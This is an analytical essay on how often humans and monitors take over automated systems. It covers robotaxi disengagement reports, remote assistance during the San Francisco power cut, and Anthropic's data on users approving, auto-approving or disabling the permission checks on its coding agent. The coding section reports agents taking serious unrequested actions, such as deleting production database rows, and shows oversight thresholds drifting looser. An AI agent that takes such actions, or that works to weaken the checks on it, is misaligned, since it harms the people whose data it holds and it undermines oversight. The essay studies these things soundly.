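Nuro's disengagement rate rose too much to be chance. At its 2024 rate, the company would have had about 77 disengagements in 2025 rather than 244. Consumer Watchdog, which was campaigning against a ballot measure backed by Nuro's partner Uber, took the increase as a sign that the technology wasn't ready. That may be right, but Nuro was also preparing a new robotaxi with Uber and the carmaker Lucid, and a new vehicle, harder routes or stricter instructions to drivers would also raise the rate. An outsider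 can't tell these explanations apart from the totals and would have to look for the answer in the written descriptions of each event.

*Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (Crowe, 2021) reports that in 2020 Waymo drove 29,945 miles per disengagement and Cruise drove 28,520. In 2025 Waymo drove about a third fewer miles per disengagement than it had in 2020, yet by that September it was providing more than a million passenger trips a month in California. The drop probably occurred because Waymo's test drivers were by then spending their time on the places and vehicles it did not yet trust without them, rather than because its cars had become worse at driving.

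### Why the rate cannot rank companies

The California DMV (2019) warned that the reports were not meant for comparing companies or drawing broad conclusions about technical ability, and it repeated the warning about comparing companies with the final set of reports.

Rankings appeared every year anyway. The 2018 table in *Waymo autonomous vehicles leave Apple in the dust* (Crowe, 2019) runs from Waymo's 11,017 miles per disengagement down to Uber's 0.4, a ratio of more than 25,000 to one. Part of that gap was surely real. But Apple's figure of 1.1 miles, second from the bottom, depended mostly on which months Apple had counted in full.

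Disengagement rates also depend on where a company tests. Kyle Vogt, a co-founder of Cruise, claimed in 2017 that a minute of testing in San Francisco was worth about an hour in the suburbs. He had an interest in saying so, since Cruise tested mostly in the city and Waymo mostly in the suburbs, but even a smaller difference would make their reported rates misleading to compare. Suppose a car disengages once every 1,000 miles in the city and once every 20,000 in the suburbs (invented rates). A company that does 90% of its driving in the city would report about 1,100 miles per disengagement, while one that uses the same car but does 90% of its driving in the suburbs would report about 6,900.

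The rate also depends on how readily drivers take over. Templeton explains that companies train them to do so whenever they feel uncomfortable, so many takeovers are unnecessary. Waymo replays these moments in a simulator to find out what the car would have done without the takeover. It might have continued without incident, drifted harmlessly out of its lane, or crashed. A company with nervous drivers would report a worse rate than one with relaxed drivers, even though it might well be safer.

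The published rates also probably cover only cars with a test driver. According to the Assembly's paper, 4.192 million of the more than 9 million test miles in the last full year were driverless. The miles in the table for Waymo, Zoox and Nuro add up to 4.7 million, which is close to the remainder.

This matters more as companies improve. The suburban company in the example drove 90,000 suburban miles and 10,000 city miles. If it reaches the milestone of removing the drivers from its suburban cars, only the city miles stay in the rate, which drops from 6,900 miles per disengagement to 1,000 even though the car hasn't changed. Driverless miles made up 12% of California's test miles in 2023–24, according to figures in the California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders*, and nearly half the following year. Commercial service left even more miles out of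 the reports. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, and it didn't have to report disengagements for any it drove under its deployment permit.

### Whether publication made drivers intervene less

The companies judged the metric differently at different times. Waymo (2019) wrote that a lower rate showed its cars were getting better at handling a wide variety of situations. A year later, the company said on Twitter that disengagements gave no relevant insight into what its system could do, even though its rate had improved again. Vogt called it a myth that disengagements showed whether a car was ready for commercial use. Jim McPherson, a lawyer who specializes in autonomous vehicles, told Claims Journal that some of these objections were valid and some came across as disingenuous, because the companies weren't adequately explaining the circumstances of each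 event. His criticism was fair, since the rule required a description clear enough for a non-technical reader and nothing prevented companies from writing more.

A more serious objection is that publishing the count could change the behaviour it measures. A cautious test driver might take over 100 times in 100,000 miles and prevent five crashes. Another might wait for clearer signs of danger, take over 40 times over the same distance and prevent four. The second driver's rate is 2.5 times better, at 2,500 miles per disengagement instead of 1,000, despite one more crash. In classifier terms, the second driver is a monitor with a higher threshold, and publishing the rate rewards a higher threshold.

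Chris Urmson, then the chief executive of Aurora, said that measuring by disengagement rate creates an "odd incentive", because drivers feel under pressure and hesitate to "engage". It is unclear whether he meant that they hesitate to take over or to switch the automation on. Hesitating to switch it on is less dangerous, but it also makes the rate look better, because drivers then keep the hardest miles out of the count.

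Urmson had a stake in the question, because Aurora had managed only about 100 miles per disengagement in 2018 and was moving its testing into simulation. His remark is also a statement rather than a measurement, and the reports can't settle whether he was right. They don't record cases where a driver should have taken over but didn't, and a rise in miles per disengagement could equally come from better cars, easier roads or a narrower definition. They do show that any such pressure had limits, since Nuro published a rate three times worse than its last one. A company could have looked for the effect by replaying moments when its drivers did not take over and counting the near misses, but the state never required that.

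The clearest change of threshold on record came in July 2018, when Apple changed how it counted disengagements, though its drivers may have been exactly as cautious as they were in June.

### The April 2026 rules

The DMV at first planned to expand disengagement reporting. Its August 2024 draft would have made the reports monthly and added reporting duties for deployed vehicles, and San Francisco's transport agency welcomed both changes in a letter (SFMTA, 2024). A California Legislature bill that year, *CA AB3061*, would have required disengagement reports from deployed cars too.

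Manufacturers opposed any expansion and argued that other measures had a closer link to safety. The DMV came round to their view. In December 2025 it published a revision that removed the disengagement reports altogether, as described in Transport Topics' *California Advances New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*, and the final rules passed on 28 April 2026. They replace the old count with three others:

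| New report | What counts | Which vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | A test driver takes over because a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably | Testing with a driver, and deployment |
| Immobilization | A driverless car stops in an active traffic lane and cannot continue until somebody retrieves it or drives it, on site or remotely | Driverless testing, and deployment |
| Hard braking | The car brakes at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and loses at least 3 m/s (about 7 mph), where the speed limit is 35 mph or more | Testing only |

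Companies must also report their miles under both kinds of permit, which supplies the denominators.

The California DMV explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights". It says the old rule required companies to report "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions". But the old definition covered only detected failures and takeovers that safety required, so companies did not have to report a driver switching the system off at the end of a shift.

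The difference affects how strong the DMV's argument is. If the rule covered every deactivation, Apple's selective count fell far short of it, as presumably did any report with only 20 events in 1.2 million miles. If the rule applied as written, routine events should never have been in the reports, and the DMV could have addressed over-reporting by enforcing or clarifying the definition.

The department also accepted the complaint that disengagement reports could be burdensome. It is hard to believe they were under the definitions companies used. Waymo, Zoox and Nuro did nearly all of the testing with drivers in the last full year, and they filed 438 rows in total. But the industry was fighting a proposal to extend the reporting duty to deployed fleets, which would have added many more rows.

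### What the public gained and lost

The biggest improvement is that companies now have to report immobilizations, which burden other people and which the old reports left out for deployed cars. Until now the DMV knew of stuck cars only through social media and news reports, according to the Assembly's paper. Companies must state how many minutes each car stood still, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stopped on rail tracks, and whether several of their cars got stuck at once. This information would have been useful after the San Francisco power outage. The definition of an immobilization still excludes a car that blocks a lane for ten minutes and then drives off on a remote assistant's advice.

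Hard braking can also be a false alarm, though it isn't a takeover because the car keeps driving itself. A car that brakes for a plastic bag may get hit from behind. Federal regulators investigated Cruise over this sort of problem, and rear-end collisions made up 58% of the autonomous-vehicle crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022. The new reports include the type of object the car identified as its reason for braking, which should help outsiders spot some needless stops. However, the DMV dropped a proposal to make companies describe the factors behind each event, and the 35 mph floor excludes slower city streets.

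Companies no longer have to report routine takeovers by test drivers, and they may be able to leave out others too. Suppose a driver takes over because the car hasn't slowed down for a cyclist. The sensors work and the software runs as written, but it has misjudged where the cyclist is going. The second ground of the old definition plainly covered this case. The new rule covers it only if the misjudgement is a malfunction that prevents the system from driving reliably "on a sustained basis". The department could read those words broadly, since its definition includes degraded performance, but a company could also leave the event out in good faith. The hard-braking report may not cover it either, because it applies only while the car is in autonomous mode, and the driver has just switched that off.

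Takeovers like this one are valuable evidence because they show a danger that the car's own checks missed and a person caught. Precautionary takeovers, which are the human monitor's false alarms, matter too. Their number over time was a flawed measure, but it was the only public sign of how readily test drivers stepped in. A company can now tell its drivers to wait longer before taking over, and the figures it has to publish won't necessarily change. However, if Urmson was right about the pressure on drivers, no longer publishing the count should relieve some of it.

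The DMV could have stopped publicising miles per disengagement but kept the record of each disengagement and added a field for what a replay showed. Ending the reports also left a gap in the data. The last reports run through November 2025, and the new reporting duties began 120 days after the rules took effect, which was late August 2026 if the count runs from their approval. For the nine months between, it seems companies did not have to report a test driver's takeover to the state unless there was a crash.

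## Remote assistance and stopped vehicles in driverless fleets

A robotaxi in commercial service has no test driver to take the wheel. When its software can't resolve a situation, it sends a question to a remote worker, who may be in another country. Most of what the public knows about this help comes from letters that companies wrote to a US senator and from the aftermath of a power cut in San Francisco.

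### From the car's doubt to an answer

When a Waymo car reaches a junction where the traffic lights have gone dark, it treats the junction as a four-way stop. It usually crosses unaided, but sometimes it first asks a person to confirm that it can go. Waymo's system passes the request to an available agent with the right certification. The signal typically takes about 150 milliseconds to reach a centre in the United States and 250 to reach one in the Philippines. In its letter to Markey, Waymo put the average time from request to answer at "a matter of seconds". After answering, the agent returns to a shared pool to wait for the next request.

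Many remote assistance requests don't interrupt driving, but those made at junctions where the traffic lights are out can. In a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi passenger services, Waymo (2026) explained that a car uncertain about such a junction waits there until a remote agent responds.

Waymo's remote agents can suggest a path but can't steer, and the car checks each suggestion against what its sensors detect. In one company video, a car delays taking a suggested route because a cyclist is about to enter it. If the connection fails, the car looks for a place to pull over. Waymo sends somebody to fetch the car if advice isn't enough. Tesla's remote staff, unlike Waymo's, can drive a stopped car at up to 10 mph as a last resort, which may clear a lane sooner than waiting for a person to arrive.

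### Why companies withhold the rate

On 3 February 2026 Senator Edward J. Markey sent 14 questions to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. In one, he asked how often remote sessions occur, for example per mile or per trip, and in what share of them a person's input changes the vehicle's plan. His office reported that none of the seven companies disclosed how often staff intervene.

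Their reasons varied. Waymo called the figures trade secrets that would reveal its engineering progress and growth plans to competitors. Tesla also cited trade secrets and skipped the question in its numbered answers. Nuro wrote that the details Markey wanted could create security vulnerabilities, compromise privacy or reveal proprietary information. May Mobility objected that companies' rates aren't comparable and said its own was changing too fast for past results to be a guide. Interiano wrote only that Aurora's frequency "varies" and that the company was confident in its procedures. Zoox described how its system works but didn't mention frequency.

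Waymo also argued that the raw number of requests is not material to judging its cars, because the cars resolve most requests before an agent answers. That is a good objection to publishing the raw number alone, but Markey had also asked for the share of sessions that changed the car's plan, which would have dealt with much of the problem. The security argument seems weak for a fleet-wide average, since an attacker would learn little from knowing how often cars need help. Outsiders can't easily judge how much the rate would help a competitor.

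Motional came closest to giving data. In 2022 about 90% of its remote interactions involved unusual stationary obstacles, and by 2026 the share had fallen to about 6%. The company presents this as progress, and it probably is, but the share alone isn't enough to tell whether remote interactions became less frequent overall. Their overall rate would have fallen by 89% if all other interactions stayed as common as before, but risen fifteenfold if those involving obstacles did.

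Markey's office sees frequent help as a sign that the cars are less autonomous than companies claim. A car could also have a high rate because it is set to request help readily when uncertain. A public ranking might discourage such requests, much as Urmson feared that disengagement rates discouraged test drivers from taking over. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reports that Markey has asked federal safety officials to investigate and is working on legislation.

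### What Waymo's staffing figures imply

Waymo published enough in February 2026 for a rough estimate of how much agent time remote assistance takes. It had about 70 agents on duty for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. Seventy agents working around the clock supply 705,600 minutes a week. Waymo gives more than 400,000 rides a week, so that is at most about 1.8 agent-minutes per ride, or 11 seconds per mile.

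Waymo doesn't publish what its agents cost, so the hourly costs in the table, which include overheads, are invented. About half of the agents work in the United States and half in the Philippines, so the table assumes an even split on every shift.

| | Lower estimate | Higher estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Agent in the Philippines, per hour | $10 | $20 |
| Agent in the United States, per hour | $30 | $60 |
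| Cost per ride | $0.59 | $1.18 |
| Cost per mile | 6 cents | 12 cents |
| Cost per year | $12 million | $24 million |

These figures cover all the time agents are available, including when they are idle. If agents were busy 40% of the time, they would spend about 42 seconds per ride handling requests.

The estimate is not enough to work out the request rate that Waymo withheld. If agents were busy 40% of the time and each request took 30 seconds, they would answer one request about every 7 miles the fleet drove. But the 70 agents include the team that handles collisions and talks to police, so the average request could take longer. At five minutes per request, they would answer one about every 70 miles.

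It also leaves out the crews who collect stuck cars. If one ride in 1,000 needed a retrieval at $150 (both figures invented), that would add 15 cents per ride. It also omits delays to other people. A three-minute stop that holds up ten other vehicles takes half an hour of their occupants' time, which isn't part of Waymo's payroll costs.

### What Cruise disclosed in 2023

Cruise is the only large operator whose intervention rate became public, and it confirmed the figure only after a newspaper had published one. In November 2023, shortly after Cruise grounded its fleet following a collision, the New York Times reported that workers intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles and that the company had 1.5 operations workers per vehicle. Nexa (2023), an Italian internet research centre, reproduces the passage.

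Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, said its cars received remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time in complex urban environments. The company said a session typically occurred every four to five miles, with one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars, according to Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles*. It also said that cars often started a session before it was certain they would need help, and that assistants gave them information but did not control them.

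Both staffing figures can be right. Staffing one desk around the clock, all week, takes at least four full-time workers, so one assistant per 15 to 20 cars means roughly 0.2 to 0.3 workers per car. The other 1.2 or so workers per car presumably did different jobs, such as maintenance and retrieval. If Waymo's operation is similar, the estimate in the table covers a small part of its staff costs.

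Waymo's ratio of 43 vehicles per agent is two to three times Cruise's, but it counts the whole fleet, including cars that are parked or charging. At an assumed average speed of 15 mph, Waymo's four million miles a week would mean about 1,600 cars on the road at any moment, or 23 per agent. If Cruise counted only cars in service, most of the difference disappears. At that speed, Waymo also has enough agents to help its cars for up to 4.4% of their driving time, so the staffing figures don't show that its cars need less help than Cruise's did. Waymo's cars may well need less help, however, since the company reports that improvements have materially reduced its requests per mile.

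By Cruise's figures, an assistant would have been busy between 30% and 80% of the time, and the upper end leaves little room for a surge in requests. Vogt nevertheless wrote that "there isn't a huge cost benefit to optimizing much further", because human review was useful in some situations. This is some evidence against a constant pressure to reduce human help. But he was probably thinking of the cost of staff time, not the disruption that a stopped fleet would soon cause for other people in San Francisco.

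### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo detected unlit traffic lights from about noon, and its cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. At around 5 pm, the cars' requests for confirmation from remote staff rose well above their usual volume. Answers slowed, and some cars stopped at unlit junctions while they waited. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. Network delay, which Markey's office examined in detail, added little to these waits. A signal takes a quarter of a second to reach the Philippines, while the cars' requests were queued for minutes.

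Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Many cars stopped more than once, although the SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, describes the stops as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. In more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself, so California's new immobilization count would not include them. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports 62 retrievals by Waymo's roadside staff or tow trucks and two cases in which first responders moved a car.

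Waymo points out that the total includes stops for ordinary congestion, and that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every stop had happened at a dark signal, there would have been about one stop for every four or five crossings. The fleet handled most junctions adequately, but the stops came close together in place and time. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that mobile networks also failed, which could have contributed to the stops, though Waymo didn't list it among the causes.

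The city had to deal with many of the consequences. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) records 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six the Saturday before. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on them, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. A disabled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire engine's route to a working fire. Stopped cars also held up at least seven public transport vehicles, one of them for 41 minutes.

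SFMTA cautions that it keeps its records to run services and that they can't cleanly separate the effect of the cars from that of the power cut. It also thinks its counts are too low because staff were too busy to write everything down. City records show first responders moving cars in at least four incidents, twice as many as Waymo knew of.

Waymo called the power cut a novel challenge. The number of requests was probably new, but dispatchers had already had trouble getting an answer from the hotline during an emergency in June 2025, when they spent 38 minutes on five calls without an effective response. Philip Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, called the December event an "operational management failure" in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. That description seems fair, because it is sensible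 for one car to stop when unsure, but when hundreds do, the company needs enough people to answer their requests.

Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo claimed confidentiality for the stop count at a hearing on 9 January. Waymo disclosed the count three weeks later without giving up the claim for future data. The city still doesn't have the location and duration of each stop, which it wants for emergency planning.

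### Was Waymo's revision a recalibration?

Three days after the power cut, Waymo announced in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it was changing when its cars request confirmation. It would give the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross junctions with dead traffic signals "more decisively". By the end of January it could mark a blackout area on the cars' maps, and a sudden rise in requests about dead signals now alerts its staff.

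Marking the blackout area is the easiest change to defend, because it gives the monitor better information. A signal can look dark because the power is off or because the cameras have failed to detect a light that is on. Suppose, using invented rates, that on a normal day one signal in 10,000 is really dark and a car misreads one working signal in 40,000 as dark. One in five signals that look dark is then working, and may be red, so a check is worthwhile. If a blackout darkens half the signals in a district, only about one in 40,000 signals that look dark is working, even though the camera error rate is the same. With the blackout area marked, a car can therefore request checks far less often without any change to its threshold.

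But a dark junction has dangers besides a misread signal. Police were directing traffic by hand at some of them, other drivers may not take turns, and the power can return while a car is crossing. Knowing about the blackout does not make these hazards less likely. Waymo says the agent verifies that it is "safe and appropriate to proceed", so the check may have guarded against them too.

Waymo's second reason was that it had introduced the checks "out of an abundance of caution" in its early deployment and was now refining them to match its current scale. A needless request does cause more delay when many cars are queuing for the same agents, but the size of the fleet is not evidence of how often an unconfirmed crossing would go wrong.

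The 7,000 successful crossings don't supply that evidence either, because they took place under the old rules and an agent may have helped with the hardest ones. Even if all 7,000 had been unaided and harmless, the true rate of harm could be as high as about one in 2,300 crossings (the upper 95% confidence limit).

A more useful figure would be how often agents told a car at a dark signal not to go. If they did so once in 10,000 requests, the checks did far more harm than they prevented during the power cut, but if it was once in 50, removing most of the checks would be hard to justify. Waymo logs every interaction, so it could count these answers and may have done so before the announcement. It has not published this share or any measure of crossings that should have prompted a request but didn't. On the public evidence, the revision made the monitor better informed and probably also less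 strict, and outsiders can't tell whether the loosening was a recalibration or threshold drift.

The direction of the change is also a problem for Cook and Rasmussen's account, in which a well-publicised accident makes an organisation more cautious. Here the cars became less cautious after bad publicity about takeovers.

Some of Waymo's other changes do not alter the threshold. The company told city supervisors in March that it had improved staffing for major incidents, trained its hotline staff further and set up a way to prioritise urgent problems. It would not say how many people it had added for surges. Zoox told Markey in a letter that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and can call in more of them or take cars out of service. Taking cars out of service reduces the number of rides, but each remaining car can stay as cautious as before.

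### When the advice is wrong

Fast answers help only if they are correct. At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside approached a school bus that was picking up children in Austin, Texas. The bus was flashing its red lights and had both stop arms out, and Texas law requires drivers in both directions to stop. The car passed the bus, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

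The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. After three others passed the bus, the car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The car behind followed, and nobody crashed. Six vehicles passed the bus in total that morning, so human drivers made the same mistake, but the Waymo car had correctly stopped and then drove on because of the agent's answer.

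Markey's office cites the Austin case to dispute the companies' assurance that their cars ignore dangerous advice. The case is good evidence for the narrower point that this safeguard is weaker when a car requests help with a fact it can't reliably determine itself. A car can reject a suggested path when its sensors detect a cyclist in the way, but in Austin the car had less information of its own to check the agent's answer against. It could still have required a second opinion before passing a possible school bus, though this would have meant more waiting and more staff time.

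Critics had raised two explanations, overseas staffing and network delay, that fit this case poorly. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reported that Markey and Representative Buddy Carter had objected to Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines, but this agent worked in Novi, Michigan. The stop arms stayed out the whole time, so network delay is also unlikely to explain the answer. The agent may have had a poor view, misunderstood the question or answered too quickly. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause, and Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months (*NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*).

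Remote advice can't account for the whole school-bus problem. Texas officials had reported that Waymo cars illegally passed stopped school buses at least 19 times before the company recalled its software in December 2025, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). The wrong remote advice in Austin came a month after that recall, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports another pass on 25 March. The public accounts don't show how many of these cases involved a remote agent.

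The Austin request could look like a success in a log of operational costs, since an agent answered, the car moved on and nobody had to retrieve it. Waymo measures its agents on correctness as well as handling time, and this bus had cameras, but similar errors elsewhere could go unnoticed. The number of unnoticed errors depends partly on how often cars ask for help, which the companies withheld. If agents answered one request per ride and got one in 10,000 wrong (both rates are invented), Waymo's cars would receive about 40 wrong answers a week.

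## What product data show about language-model agents

Anthropic and OpenAI have published more about how often people and monitors stop their coding agents than the robotaxi companies have about remote assistance. Most of the figures come from posts that announce or promote a feature, and they cover users' responses to takeovers much better than the takeovers' operational cost.

### What a takeover costs and what a provider can log

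Claude Code's original default was to stop before running a command or changing a file and ask the user for permission. This permission prompt is one of five kinds of takeover that users of such agents meet:

| Takeover | Cost to the user | What the provider can log | Missing from the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission prompt | Time to answer, and an idle agent until then | The command, the answer, the wait | Whether the user read the command |
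| Blocked action | Usually one retry, sometimes the whole run | The action and what the agent tried next | Whether the action was dangerous |
| Refusal | The answer, or the time to rephrase | The request and any new wording | Whether the user gave up |
| Switch to a weaker model | Quality and often speed | Which model answered | Mistakes the stronger model would have avoided |
| Account limit | Some or all access, possibly for days | The account and the duration | Work the user postponed or moved elsewhere |

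How much time is lost to a permission prompt depends mainly on whether anyone is there to answer it. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) quotes Kai Zhou, an engineer at Nuro, who started an agent at 10 pm and found three proposed code changes waiting after it had run until 5 am. A prompt at 10:05 pm would have taken Zhou a few seconds to answer at the desk, but with Zhou asleep it would have stopped the agent for nearly the whole night.

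Providers also can't log all agents equally well. Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish, but many customers build their own agents on its programming interface (API). Anthropic receives these agents' requests separately, can't reliably group them into sessions, and doesn't know whether a person checks the results later. It can therefore calculate takeovers per session for Claude Code but not for most of its customers' agents.

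### More auto-approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code as they gain experience, using accounts opened after 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also became more common, rising from 5% of turns among users with about ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

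These figures could mean that experienced users supervise less, since they give up the chance to stop an action before it happens about twice as often as new users. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* tends toward this interpretation, and says that experienced users grant agents more freedom but don't intervene much more often. Anthropic thinks instead that experienced users supervise differently, letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. New users rarely need to interrupt because they approve each step.

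Longer turns give users more time to interrupt, which weakens the rise in interruptions as evidence for Anthropic's interpretation. If experienced users' turns last 1.8 times as long as those of less experienced users, an increase from 5% to 9% of turns interrupted means no change in interruptions per minute. Anthropic doesn't publish turn length by user experience. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more human input, as Anthropic acknowledges.

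Most interruptions also seem to have little to do with danger. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 of them by cause. Most often, users were supplying missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Other users had received enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. If the same mix applies to experienced users, they interrupt to correct the agent or give it context in only about 3% of turns, and few of those corrections are likely to concern safety.

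Counting every stop the agent makes by itself as a safety takeover would also greatly overstate the number of takeovers. Claude Code asks for clarification more often than users interrupt it, and it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But 35% of its stops were to offer the user a choice between approaches, and only 11% were to seek approval or confirmation before acting.

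An interruption can also come too late to undo a mistake. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of actions on its API are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A user who notices a mistake a minute later can therefore usually undo it, but at that rate a task of 200 actions would include 1.6 irreversible ones on average.

It is also unclear how much individual users changed. The study appeared on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged nearly five a day since September. People who use an agent that heavily may have been more willing to trust it from the start. Because manual approval was the default, some of the rise in auto-approval may also come from users finding a setting they already wanted.

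The average number of interventions per session by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. A better agent needs less correction, so the fall is not evidence of carelessness. On the API, where tasks vary more, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones. Claude classified the actions and sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so both percentages are upper bounds.

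The data show a change in how people supervise agents, but not whether watching and interrupting catches as many dangerous actions as requiring approval for each action. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers measured only approval. In a similar experiment, researchers could plant a harmless imitation of a dangerous command in auto-approved sessions and count how often users stop the agent in time.

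### How users loosen their own monitor

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in its earlier account of how it built the coding monitor. Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval.

This contrast suggests, but doesn't prove, that people read plans and approve prompts without reading them. A user may reject a plan because it is slow or solves the wrong problem, whereas most commands are routine. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. The paid testers approved 86% of the planted dangerous commands, which is stronger evidence of careless approval.

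Settings files are direct evidence that users loosen their own monitor. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets the agent run certain shell commands without asking. Such a rule can be narrow, such as one allowing only a code-formatting tool. But 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% had rules such as one allowing any Python program. Anthropic considers these essentially equivalent to allowing every command, because a program can run almost anything. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are percentages of all users or of those with rules, so the share of users with a rule this broad is either about 48% or about 24%.

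Anthropic says the share is growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks. Some of that growth is automatic, because a rule stays in the file until somebody deletes it and older accounts have had more time to collect one. The 62% of users who have ever bypassed the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands is also a cumulative figure. The 25% of interactive sessions that start with permission checks off is a better measure of current behaviour.

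Much of this is probably threshold drift. Someone who has approved 300 Python commands without harm can be 95% confident only that fewer than about one in 100 is harmful. A rule that allows all Python programs also covers programs the agent hasn't written yet, including any written by a future model. Turning off the checks can still be sensible if the agent works in an isolated environment with nothing valuable in it. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the 25% of sessions ran in such an environment.

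These figures fit Rasmussen's account of migration better than the evidence from factories does. A plant that wants to shrink a robot's stop zone needs a new risk assessment, but a programmer can remove a check in a second. The programmer also both suffers the delays and sets the threshold, but isn't necessarily the one harmed by a miss, because a deleted database may belong to the whole company.

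Automated checking, which Anthropic calls auto mode, changes the threshold in different directions for different users. It adds a monitor for users who had turned off the checks, but Anthropic wrote that it is "arguably a regression" for those who read every command carefully. Auto mode suspends the broadest rules while it is on, and they apply again as soon as the user leaves it. When Anthropic made auto mode the default, it left existing default settings in place, so people who had chosen to start without checks could continue to do so, although some users got a one-time prompt to switch.

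### Harm in flagged sessions

To see whether auto mode reduces harm in real use, Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. All came from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session for how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The rate was lower in auto mode at every level of severity Anthropic tested.

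The result is encouraging, but the percentages cover only flagged sessions. Suppose that each mode has 100,000 sessions, that 63 of them contain serious harm, and that the safety systems flag all 63. If the systems flag 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, the shares are 6.3% and 2.4%, even though serious harm is equally common in both modes. Anthropic doesn't publish the share of all sessions that it flagged in each mode, or the number of sessions it graded.

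People also choose the mode to suit the work. Vorwerck quotes Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto, who switches out of auto mode and checks each action by hand when working on production infrastructure. Anthropic recommends the same for high-stakes changes. Manual sessions would then include more of the work in which a mistake does serious damage, and would look worse even if the reviewer was as good as the classifier. Auto mode sessions may run longer, which would bias the comparison the other way by giving them more chances to go wrong. A fairer comparison would match sessions by task and access rights, and count harm per action as well as per session.

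### Do permission prompts cost a fifth of output?

Anthropic also reports that among adopters on its business plans, auto mode users "ship about 25% more PRs" (pull requests). If prompts accounted for the entire difference, removing them would raise output from 100 to 125, so prompts would have been reducing possible output by a fifth.

Anthropic doesn't say whether it compared these users with other people or with their own earlier work. If it compared them with other people, the difference could exist without auto mode having any effect. Before auto mode came out, Zhou had built a substitute in which a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent the rest to a person. Martin Emde, who works on Gusto's AI tools for developers, has started 2,425 Claude Code sessions since December. Enthusiasts like these probably produced more code than their colleagues even before they used auto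 mode. Suppose an average developer ships 10 pull requests a month and a future adopter ships 12. If auto mode raises the adopter's output to 12.5, the adopter ships 25% more than average, even though auto mode increased their output by only about 4%.

A before-and-after comparison would be confounded because models, projects and users' skills all changed in the same months. The type of work may also have changed. Nuro's overnight agents repeatedly try to improve a measurable score, a task much better suited to running unattended than a vague request for a redesign.

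Even a reliable 25% would not isolate the effect of prompts. Some adopters had previously worked with the checks off, so auto mode gave them more interruptions. A pull request may also be small or need a lot of fixing, in which case the time colleagues spend reviewing it offsets some of the time saved on prompts.

The time spent clicking seems too short to explain the loss of a fifth of the working day. At 100 prompts a day and five seconds each, a developer loses about eight minutes. A fifth of an eight-hour day is 96 minutes, or about 58 seconds per prompt. That is plausible only if agents often sit idle while the developer is in a meeting or asleep, or if each prompt disrupts the developer's other work.

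Anthropic could get a better estimate from its own rollout. When auto mode became the default on Team plans, it remained optional for Enterprise customers. Comparing the change in output across all Team accounts with the change across all Enterprise accounts, whether or not they used auto mode, would reduce self-selection bias. Making auto mode the default for randomly chosen accounts first would be even better. Garner Health, a healthcare company, also avoided relying on volunteers by making auto mode the default for all 550 employees, but Vorwerck gives no output figures for the company.

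### From a blocked action to a retry or a person

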